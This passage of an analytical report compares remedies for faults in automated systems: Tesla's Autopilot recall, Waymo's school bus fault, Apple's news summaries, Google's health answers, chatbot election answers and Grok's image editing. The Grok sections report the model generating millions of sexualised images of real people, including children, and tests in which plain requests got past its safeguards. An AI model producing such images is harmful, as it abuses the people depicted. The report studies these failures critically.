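The 20 crashes after the update still included all three types. Their proportions were almost the same as before, so there is no sign that the remedy worked better against one type than another, though with so few crashes a real difference could easily be missed. The proportions also can't show whether crashes became rarer, because they would be the same whether the update had halved all three types or done nothing.

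To find out whether crashes became rarer, NHTSA would need to know how far people drove on Autopilot with and without the update. Even then, 20 crashes would give only a rough estimate, because a count of 20 is consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about 12 to 31 crashes for a period like this.

The count of 20 crashes may also be too low. Most came from reports that companies must file under a standing order on automated driving. In October 2025, NHTSA notified Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) of an audit because the company had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. If Tesla was also filing late in early 2024, NHTSA would have missed some crashes when it opened the query that April.

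In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA requested weekly mileage since the recall, divided by whether Autopilot was on and, when it was, whether the car had the remedy. With these figures, investigators could compare updated cars with cars still waiting for the update in the same week, although owners who install updates promptly may also drive more carefully. NHTSA also asked for the number of warnings, strikes and suspensions, and asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent.

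Tesla's answers were originally due on 1 July 2024, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) extended the deadline to 28 August for some of the questions, including those about the suspension and the larger alerts. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December 2026, so the query may still be open more than two and a half years after it began. The agency can demand usage data, but the public still doesn't know whether the remedy reduced crashes.

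### Remedies that drivers can get round

In early tests with the cabin camera obscured, NHTSA found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. These tests don't show how the update performs when the camera can see the driver. But some Teslas have no cabin camera, and drivers can cover the camera in those that do.

Drivers can also avoid the single-pull setting. Tesla left it off by default in cars already on the road, so owners have to find it in a menu and switch it on. They can then switch it off again, and NHTSA's testers were able to do so while driving.

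Suppose, to use two invented figures, that the setting prevents half of the crashes that follow an accidental override and that one driver in ten switches it on. It would then prevent about 5% of those crashes, while the completion rate would still be 98.8%. The benefit might be even smaller, since drivers who look for a safety setting are probably less likely to crash anyway. NHTSA asked Tesla how many cars had the setting on each week, but the answer does not appear to be public.

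There is a reasonable case for making such a change optional, because drivers get used to their controls and a car that suddenly behaves differently could confuse them. This would justify explaining the change first, or letting drivers reverse it while parked. It's harder to see why they should be able to reverse it while driving.

Tesla can also alter the remedy. After the recall, it changed both the sensitivity of the closer monitoring that follows activation and the period over which the software measures attention. NHTSA did not specify whether this made the checks stricter or looser. A new brake part stays in the car until somebody removes it, but a company can weaken a software remedy in a later update without changing the recall's completion rate.

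Tesla also released two related updates outside the recall, one meant to reduce crashes from skidding on wet roads and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in turning lanes. NHTSA asked why Tesla had not included them in the recall, since they appeared to address the same concerns. The separate updates also make the recall harder to evaluate. If crashes on wet roads fell in 2024, the cause might be the recall, the wet-road update or both.

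### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars stopped, but some set off again too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025 that reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

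Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting behind or beside a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. Neither function was dangerous alone, which may be why testing missed the fault.

Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. That day, possibly in the same incident, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

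Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. On 30 October, 38 days after the first known case, a company safety committee approved an update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo began installing it on 5 November and had updated every car by 17 November.

This was much faster than Tesla's recall, partly because Waymo owns all its cars, so it does not have to wait for anyone to accept an update. Passengers also cannot switch the remedy off.

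On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue a formal recall. The company filed it on 10 December, when all 3,067 affected vehicles already had the update. The recall changed nothing in the cars, but it put the defect on the public record. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations connected with the fault, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

### A request to stop during school hours

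Rather than wait to see whether the update worked, the school district in Austin, Texas, demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The demand came in a letter of 20 November quoted by All Global News. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the district told NHTSA of five incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software.

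Some of those five cars may not yet have received the update, because the rollout lasted until 17 November. But the district also reported an incident on 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. On 24 November, NHTSA had emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating during the hours in question or planned to.

Waymo refused the request. When it announced the recall on 5 December, it said it believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance", according to *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025). Axios adds that Waymo considered its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Atlanta's schools made a similar request, according to Education Week (2026).

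The district was asking Waymo to throttle its service by time of day. Waymo could have done so within a day, and parking the cars would have stopped them from passing buses during those hours, whatever the cause of the fault. It would also have closed the service for over eight hours a day, including both rush hours. In 2023, California imposed a less drastic limit on Waymo's rival Cruise by having it run fewer cars.

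Stopping the service would have had less benefit because some passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, who also pass school buses. The size of this effect is hard to judge without knowing how often each kind of driver does so. Waymo's Safety Board looked at such figures for human drivers before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give them. Comparing Waymo with human drivers can help in judging whether it should have stopped its service, but not whether the update worked.

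In 2026, Waymo temporarily limited its cars' driving because of other faults. After some cars drove into standing water on faster roads, the company tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. All affected vehicles had these changes by 20 April (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) describes a similar step that June, when Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix for 3,871 vehicles that might enter closed construction zones.

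Waymo had no permanent fix in either of these cases, but in November 2025 it thought it already had one. Its refusal in Austin therefore depended on whether an update that had been running on the whole fleet for less than three weeks worked. A limit of a month or two would have given the company time to check that it did.

### A mistake by a person

An incident on 12 January 2026 shows one way the violations could continue after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not regulate manufacturers, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus picking up children. It then sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active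 signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, one of them following the Waymo car. Nobody crashed.

The software had acted correctly at first, so this doesn't look like the fault that Waymo described in its recall. The update stopped the cars from putting the bus's progress ahead of the duty to wait, but it could not stop a remote worker from giving the wrong answer. Waymo could have reduced this risk by requiring the car to wait whenever its own sensors suggest an active school bus, whatever the worker says. Cars would sometimes wait unnecessarily, but that seems a minor drawback near children.

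NHTSA had suspected such a gap. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, it asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped bus.

By late January, Austin had documented 23 incidents, and Education Week quotes a district spokesperson saying they continued after the recall. The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January. On the same day, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, and the child suffered minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened a separate investigation into that collision, which did not involve passing a stopped school bus.

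### Most incidents came after the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into the school bus update. Most of the incidents it had identified in its earlier investigation occurred after 17 November 2025, when every car had the new software. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. The report gives six violations in Atlanta and 19 in Austin, the latter probably an earlier count than Education Week's 23.

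The majority of incidents coming after the update shows that the problem continued, but not that the rate rose. How the rate changed depends on when NHTSA stopped counting. If the count ran from the first known case until the query opened, it covered 56 days before the update was complete and 354 days after. Incidents could then have become 80% rarer, and most would still have come after the update. School holidays would shorten the later period somewhat, while growth in Waymo's fleet would increase the count.

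If NHTSA instead stopped counting in late January, the two periods would be about the same length. If most of the cases then came after the update, that would suggest the update had done very little. Publicity could explain part of the increase, though probably less in Austin, where the school district relies on cameras on its buses.

The best measure would be the number of violations per hundred times a Waymo car meets a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked for the number of such encounters in December 2025, so it may be able to calculate this rate. The public cannot, because the agency has marked the total number of incidents as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

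Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March". *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports the same claim, which is the best evidence in the company's favour. Waymo received 12 citations in about seven weeks in the autumn of 2025, so about seven months without one would be a large improvement, even allowing for the summer holidays.

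However, citations miss many violations. Waymo's first known case did not lead to one, and Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA lists only eight citations from Austin, where the district documented at least 19 violations. A fall in citations could also mean that the authorities had become less strict. If the violations did stop in March, later software changes or better training for remote workers are more likely explanations than the November update. NHTSA opened the query to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, and it has not found that the update failed.

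### Investigations that closed after an update

Some software remedies have satisfied the regulator. In April 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into Actually Smart Summon, which lets Tesla owners move their cars short distances with a phone app. Tesla had released several updates to help the cars detect obstacles and blocked cameras. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports about 100 crashes among nearly 2.6 million vehicles. Most were low-speed collisions with objects such as parked cars, garage doors and gates, and nobody was hurt.

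NHTSA said it took no further action because the crashes were few and minor, so its decision doesn't necessarily show that the updates worked. The same number of crashes after the updates might have kept the investigation open if people had died in them.

In June 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into the loss of power steering in about 376,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. Tesla had recalled the cars in early 2025 and fixed them with a remote software update that dealt with voltage irregularities and stress on a circuit board, according to Quartz (2026). This fault is better suited to a software remedy because engineers could identify a technical cause, the update works without the driver's help, and owners soon notice if the steering becomes heavy again.

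Autopilot's defect was harder to fix because the remedy had to change how drivers behave. The school bus fault was somewhere in between, because Waymo could correct the faulty calculation, but its cars also passed buses for at least one other reason. Severity also affects how long a regulator can wait. It can tolerate a few more dented garage doors while a company improves its software, but it has to act faster when cars pass children at a bus stop.

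A software remedy can fail even when the fault is technical. In September 2024, Ford recalled some of its Maverick pickups to have dealers update the software, because the rear-view camera image could freeze while the driver was reversing. NHTSA has since received five complaints of frozen images in trucks that had the remedy, along with further reports from Ford, and it opened a recall query in October 2026. Drivers can at least see when the remedy for a fault like this has failed.

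In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) stepped up an investigation into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver assistance system. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or did not alert the driver until just before the impact. Tesla has updated the software that detects poor visibility, and NHTSA plans to examine how many cars have the update and how well it works. Drivers can't easily judge how well the update works, because they learn that a warning is missing only when they need it.

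## Apple's news summaries and Google's health answers

A company whose AI product gives false information on one subject can switch it off for that subject and leave the rest running. Apple did this for news in January 2025, and Google did it for two questions about liver tests a year later. Feature gating avoids the main weakness of the Autopilot recall because it doesn't depend on anyone behaving differently. But deciding how much to block is difficult. Apple's block was broad enough to cover a music-making app, while Google's was so narrow that readers could at first get round it by typing an abbreviation.

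### Apple and the false headlines

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for iPhones and other Apple devices, can condense several notifications into a line or two. It reached the United Kingdom in December 2024. Within days, the BBC complained to Apple about a summary of its news alerts. The summary falsely said that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself.

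On 14 December, Willison (2024) pointed out a second error. The software had summarised a *New York Times* headline about an international arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, as "Netanyahu arrested". In both cases the publisher had the facts right, but the software's error appeared to come from the publisher.

The following Thursday, Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to remove the feature, according to Cult of Mac's *Apple faces pressure to drop AI news summaries after false headline*. In early January 2025, Apple instead promised an update within weeks that would make it clearer when a notification was an AI summary. By then the feature had made more errors, including one about the tennis player Rafael Nadal (Tom's Guide's *Apple temporarily limits notification summaries in iOS 18.3 update*).

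With clearer labelling, readers would have known that software had written the headline, but not that the headline was false. The labelling might have helped the BBC's reputation more than it helped readers, who would still have had to open the article to find the mistake.

Apple went further on 16 January, at least 33 days after the BBC's complaint, by releasing a test version of iOS 18.3 that switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps. According to Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta*, the same version put the remaining summaries in italics and warned people who turned the feature on that it was unfinished and might produce unexpected results. Users could also switch off summaries for a single app from the lock screen. Apple released iOS 18.3 to the public on 27 January, more than six weeks after the complaint.

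Apple may have been slower than a chatbot company would have been because, as Willison understood it, a small model on the phone writes the summaries. If so, Apple had to change the software on each phone, and phones that stayed on the older version probably kept summarising the news.

This design also makes accuracy harder to measure. The known errors came to light because people noticed them and posted pictures, but those posts don't show how often the summaries were wrong. If the summaries never leave the phone, Apple cannot count the false ones directly. It would have to run a large sample of real headlines through the model and check the results, which outside researchers with a few iPhones could also do.

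### Blocking a category of apps

Apple blocked summaries by type of app, regardless of a notification's content. iDrop News' *Apple Shuts Down AI News Summaries in Third iOS 18.3 Beta* reported that the block covered the BBC, CNN and Apple's own News app, but also Disney+, Apple Music and the music-recording app GarageBand. It did not cover X, where many people follow the news, according to iClarified's *iOS 18.3 Beta 3 Disables Apple Intelligence Notification Summaries for Select Apps* (2025). Messaging apps also kept their summaries, so the phone could still misstate a news story sent by a friend.

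Apple blocked more summaries than it needed to, but this did little harm. People who lost the summary of a Disney+ alert still got the alert itself, which took a few more seconds to read. A company can block summaries broadly when the originals are this short and still available. Apple would have had a harder choice if it had been summarising hundred-page documents.

News summaries returned in September 2025 with iOS 26, more than seven months after Apple removed them from the public version. Users could now choose whether to have them for news and entertainment apps, and the setting carried a warning that summarising might change the meaning of a headline. This combination of a label and a choice is fairly close to Apple's first proposal. The warning's wording suggests that Apple did not think it had fixed the fault. The experiments on chatbot labels give little reason to expect such a warning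 to make people check each headline, particularly when they see it only once, in a settings menu.

### Google and the liver tests

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In early January 2026, The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that some gave dangerous health advice. One told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, advice that experts described as "really dangerous". According to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026), another wrongly listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. The mental health charity Mind also objected to the summaries' advice on psychosis and eating disorders.

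Google replied that the vast majority of its overviews were factual and that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots". It said the overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the passages it quotes from websites at the top of some search results.

When asked for the normal range of liver blood tests, Google gave numbers that did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Every number could be correct for somebody and still mislead the person reading it, so a rate of factual accuracy can miss the harm. The Independent reported that experts warned severely ill people might wrongly believe their results were normal and skip follow-up appointments.

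On 11 January, nine days after the investigation appeared online, The Guardian reported that Google had removed the overviews for two questions. According to Gizmodo (2026), they were "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. Google acted on specific phrases and left overviews on for health searches in general (Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026)). Google does not comment on individual removals, so the exact time from discovery to remedy is unknown.

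Reporters at The Guardian then tried "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", using the abbreviation for liver function test, and still got AI summaries. A few hours after the newspaper published this, TechCrunch tried the variations and got no summaries, according to TechBriefly (2026). Gizmodo found the two original questions still blocked on the Tuesday, two days after the report.

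Google may have extended the block after reading about the gap. But a missing overview is weak evidence of a deliberate block, because results vary. The Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, had repeated the same search and got different summaries drawn from different sources. A proper check would repeat each wording many times over several days.

Storyboard18 reported that on the searches without overviews, Google still offered to put the same question to AI Mode, its conversational version of search. If AI Mode gave the same bare numbers, users could still reach them with one click, so the missing overviews don't show how much the harm fell.

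### What a wider block would cost

A company can only add a question to a blocklist after somebody has found a bad answer to it. Journalists and charities might test a few dozen questions, while the public asks about the same conditions in thousands of ways. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1,000 people a day ask about normal liver results, and 400 of them use one of the ten most common wordings. Blocking those ten wordings would still leave 600 people a day with the faulty answer, even if it removed every example reported in the newspapers.

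Adding more words to the list would block some unrelated searches. In Britain, "lft" also stands for lateral flow test, the home test for Covid, so blocking every search containing those letters would affect people asking about Covid tests. A safety classifier could sort searches by meaning instead, though it would also make mistakes.

The other option is to switch off overviews for health altogether. Suppose that Google shows a million health overviews and 2% of them mislead. A complete block would prevent 20,000 misleading answers and remove 980,000 sound ones. The search results would remain, so many people would still find the same facts on a hospital's website. Others would ask a chatbot or open a worse page. How much people would lose depends on the relative sizes of these groups, which Google can find out much more easily than anyone else.

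A reasonable compromise would be for Google to block overviews for the kinds of question where a general answer is dangerous, such as how to read a test result or what to eat during cancer treatment, and leave them on for questions such as what the liver does. This would have covered both the abbreviations and the pancreatic cancer advice, which a list of liver questions misses.

Google relies partly on warnings instead. It has said that AI Overviews tell people when to seek expert advice or verify what they read. Gregory reports in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that the company plays these warnings down. Even a prominent warning might do little, because someone who has just read that their test result is normal has little reason to look further.

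### When chatbots answer questions about voting

Blocking a whole subject prevents false answers, but it doesn't improve the model's answers once the block is lifted. In 2024, Google made its Gemini chatbot decline most election questions. By September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were starting to answer questions about the American midterms. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of the chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated.

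Keeping such a block would have turned away many people. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that 0.51% of American conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer app, were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was more than 5% on Election Day. Demand therefore peaks when voters have the least time to discover and correct a wrong answer, such as an incorrect closing time for the polls.

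Anthropic let Claude answer election questions and added safeguards, described in its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). On Claude.ai, a question about registration or polling places brings up a banner that points to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information. Every conversation includes instructions on political neutrality, and Claude can search the web for recent facts. In tests with more than 600 questions about the midterms, two Claude models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time.

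Those percentages have the same weakness as a recall's completion rate. They show that the model looked something up, but not that it found a reliable page or reported it correctly. When *Washington Post* reporters had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides, the errors often came from inaccurate websites that appeared to be partly AI-written. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT guide that listed a nonexistent Missouri Senate race, and concludes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships with trusted sources did not prevent significant errors.

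### Safeguards in the app and in the developer interface

In October 2026, a nonprofit published a larger test of seven AI products, using questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, found that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. They judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

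Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web. NPR reported both statements in November.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible. Developers use this interface, called an API, to send questions to the model from their own software. The banner and the standing instructions that Anthropic describes belong to the Claude.ai app, and a developer's program does not display the banner. In 2024, Anthropic and Meta told Proof News that they had not built their chatbots' election safeguards into their APIs. The chatbot and the API could give very different answers. When asked whether climate change was a hoax, Claude answered through the API that there were reasonable arguments on multiple sides, while the chatbot firmly rejected the idea.

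But the explanation also means that products built on these APIs can lack the safeguards in the company's own app. Businesses and public bodies build such products, and the people who use them may not know which model is answering or which safeguards are missing. A company that blocks a subject only in its own app leaves it open in every other app that uses its model. Testers also have good reason to use the API, since putting thousands of questions to a chatbot by hand would be impractical.

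If the web results were comparable, missing safeguards cannot explain most of Claude's errors. The web safeguards might still have helped voters without lowering the error rate, because a banner leaves the answer unchanged. An answer with the wrong deadline counts as an error even if a banner above it links to the correct deadline, but some voters would follow the link. To show how much the banner helps, Anthropic could publish how often people clicked the link, and researchers could test whether people who saw the banner ended up with the right date.

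The nonprofit also asked some of its voting questions in Spanish for Arizona, Nevada and Texas, and 32% of the replies were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. Giving a voter no answer is safer than giving a false date only if the chatbot directs them to the correct date in a language they can read.

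## Grok's image editing: payment, function and country limits

Uneven limits across the apps and websites that offer a model matter more when the model can make sexualised pictures of real people. Elon Musk's AI company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns X, the social network formerly called Twitter. In January 2026, X limited Grok's image editing, first to paying users and then by type of picture and by country. The limits greatly reduced the number of sexualised pictures of real people that Grok posted on X, but Grok's separate app and website kept producing them.

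### From late December to the paywall

X users could have Grok alter a photo by tagging the Grok account in a reply to the post that contained it. The account then posted the new picture publicly. X also had an image-editing button. People could make pictures privately in Grok's own app and on Grok.com.

In August 2025, xAI gave the Grok.com website a "Spicy Mode" that allowed adult content, including full nudity, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics. In December, X users increasingly asked the Grok account to undress people in photos. On 28 December, the account posted an apology for sexualised images of two young girls.

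Demand rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. Both totals use data from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X.

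*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January the Grok account had posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", though a chatbot's account is a doubtful source for what its owner is doing. Musk put the responsibility on users that day, warning that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Two days later, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters, "This is not spicy. This is illegal. This is appalling" (Fortune, 2026).

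X then limited image creation through the Grok account to paying users. Conger and colleagues date this to 8 January and AI Forensics to 9 January, probably because of time zones. Either way, the limit came at least 11 days after the apology. The delay mattered because, after Musk's picture, Grok was posting an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women per day, by the lower of the two main estimates.

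### What the estimates count

Estimates of the number of sexualised images range from 1.8 million to three million, mainly because researchers counted different things. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images. It used AI software to help classify the sample and found 12,995 sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

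AI Forensics also collected 20,000 images without filtering them by content. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) describes deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh's analysis of what the Grok account posted over 24 hours.

| | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images, or 1.8 million |
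| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | People in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% of images, or 3.0 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of its sample |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |

Sampling error explains almost none of the gap. With a sample of 20,000 images, the CCDH's figure of 65% should be within one percentage point of the true share if the software classified the images correctly. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain because it is based on 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

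These methods can't establish whether the people in the pictures had consented. If a user asked for a picture of himself in swimwear, as Musk did, it would count towards the CCDH's total. But AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts, so such pictures were probably a small part of the total.

### Charging for the function

The paywall was an audience restriction. Only subscribers could get pictures from the Grok account, but they could still ask for whatever they liked. It did not apply to Grok's app or website. AI Forensics says the paywall covered both generation and editing, but its count includes only pictures from the Grok account, so it doesn't show whether the limit worked on X's edit button.

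Verified users, who are roughly the paying ones, accounted for 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If verified users had continued at the same rate, the total would have fallen by 78%. The real fall may have been smaller, because some people may have subscribed to keep using the feature.

The argument for charging is that it deters casual users and links everyone else to a means of payment. It probably does deter casual users. In its first report, AI Forensics traced its 20,000 images to 8,500 users, an average of fewer than three each, and few people would subscribe for two or three pictures. Charging has less effect on heavy users, because a subscriber pays the same fee for one picture as for a hundred. *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience's analysis of posts from 7 January, found that prolific posters were behind a substantial share of the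 abuse.

Payment also helps identify offenders less than might be expected, because abuse in public replies is fairly easy to trace whether or not the user has paid. CIR found full or partial location data for 20 of the most frequent offenders in material collected before the paywall began.

A company that knows who its users are must also act on that information. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material has said that xAI almost always leaves key details out of its reports, which makes more than 90% of them useless. Some of those reports may concern users who had never paid. xAI has itself sued at least one user, in July 2026.

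AI Forensics objects that X "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". This fairly describes the first few days, when anyone who wanted to undress a stranger in an image could pay to do it and X had a financial reason to keep the function working. Nearly half of the images in AI Forensics' sample showed nobody in minimal attire, so the paywall also blocked many harmless requests from free users while allowing harmful ones from subscribers.

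A paywall is useful as a stopgap because a company can impose it quickly and see the volume of images drop at once. But X could probably have switched off the editing of people's photos for everyone just as quickly. Users would have lost some novelty pictures, which seems minor compared with 200,000 sexualised images a day.

### Blocking the pictures themselves

On 14 January, X announced that it would no longer let anyone prompt the Grok account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". This feature gating applied to subscribers too. X also announced limits in places "where such content is illegal".

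| Date in January | Step | What it closed | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | Paywall | Image requests to the Grok account from people who did not pay | Requests from subscribers; Grok's app and website |
| By 12 | Blocks by Indonesia and Malaysia | Grok in those two countries | Grok everywhere else |
| 14–15 | Block on revealing clothing | Requests to the Grok account for such pictures of real people | Grok's app and website |
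| 14–15 | Country limits by X | Further requests where the content is illegal | Countries not on X's list, which it did not publish |

AI Forensics has the only figures that compare the same measure before and after. The share of the Grok account's images that showed people in minimal attire fell from around half in late December to less than 10% on 13 and 14 January. X announced its block only at the end of those two days, so it had probably added some unannounced filtering earlier. The paywall could explain this fall only if subscribers were much less interested in such images than other users, or if the outcry had made them more cautious.

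If the paywall cut the number of images by 78% and the share in minimal attire then fell from 53% to 10%, the Grok account was posting roughly 96% fewer minimal-attire images. Even if subscribers had doubled their use, the fall would have been about 92%. This is a much larger improvement than anyone has demonstrated for the warning labels or the car recalls, though it applies only to what Grok posted publicly on X.

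The block was fairly narrow, like Google's list of health questions. Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women into other close-fitting clothes. The block also did not cover pictures Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29% of the images of children in the CCDH's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

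### Tests of the separate chatbot

Reuters tested the Grok chatbot, not its public account, just after the announcement and again about two weeks later. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They made up scenarios in which the person in the photo had not consented. The Irish Examiner published the results in *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

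Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced the pictures in 45 of 55 attempts (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that they would use the picture to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, it produced them in 29 of 43 attempts (67%). The lower rate could easily be chance, because with so few attempts the plausible change ranges from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of three. X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked whether they had changed anything between the two rounds.

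The 24 failures are weak evidence of a safeguard, because Grok described the request as inappropriate only seven times. In other cases it gave no reply, returned a generic error, or made a picture of somebody else.

ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama produced no pictures in response to the same or nearly the same requests, so other companies had already solved most of this problem, at least for plain requests like these. CIR thinks basic safeguards explain why abuse of rival image tools has been less visible. But part of the difference is that those tools don't post their output on a social network, where researchers can count it.

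The reporters did not ask for nudity or explicit sex acts. AI Forensics found such material when it analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok, and on 20 January it reported that people could still use Grok to make sexualised images of individuals.

xAI repeatedly answered Reuters with the words "Legacy Media Lies". By November 2026, when Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, the company had changed its tone. Harrison Dupré reports a statement in which it said that Grok's protections were meant to turn down every request for explicit pictures of children or of real people. The statement blamed people who had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". That may be true of some explicit images, but AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough to get sexualised pictures from the Grok account, and Reuters found the same for the chatbot.

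In June 2026, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The finding shows that xAI had not cleared its own site of such images, but it doesn't prove that the generator was still unprotected, because people may have made them before January. Clubic adds that SpaceX put Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that a rival, Gemini, rejected one request but eventually produced a fetish-style picture of a celebrity.

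Nobody outside the company knows how many users moved from X to the app. Even if every user did, the restrictions on X would have had some value, because a picture made in private does not appear under a woman's own post, where her friends and colleagues can see it. But its maker can still send it to them or post it on X by hand.

xAI could have avoided most of this by applying one filter to every picture that Grok makes, wherever the request comes from. Companies tend to restrict the entry point that is in the news, and in this case X's public replies were where journalists and researchers could see the harm.

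### Blocking by country

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, which amounted to a withdrawal for people in those countries. The blocks covered the app and website as well as the account on X, while X's own measures had not covered all three. Both governments later lifted their blocks. India took the milder step of sending X a formal notice demanding that it stop the spread of such material.

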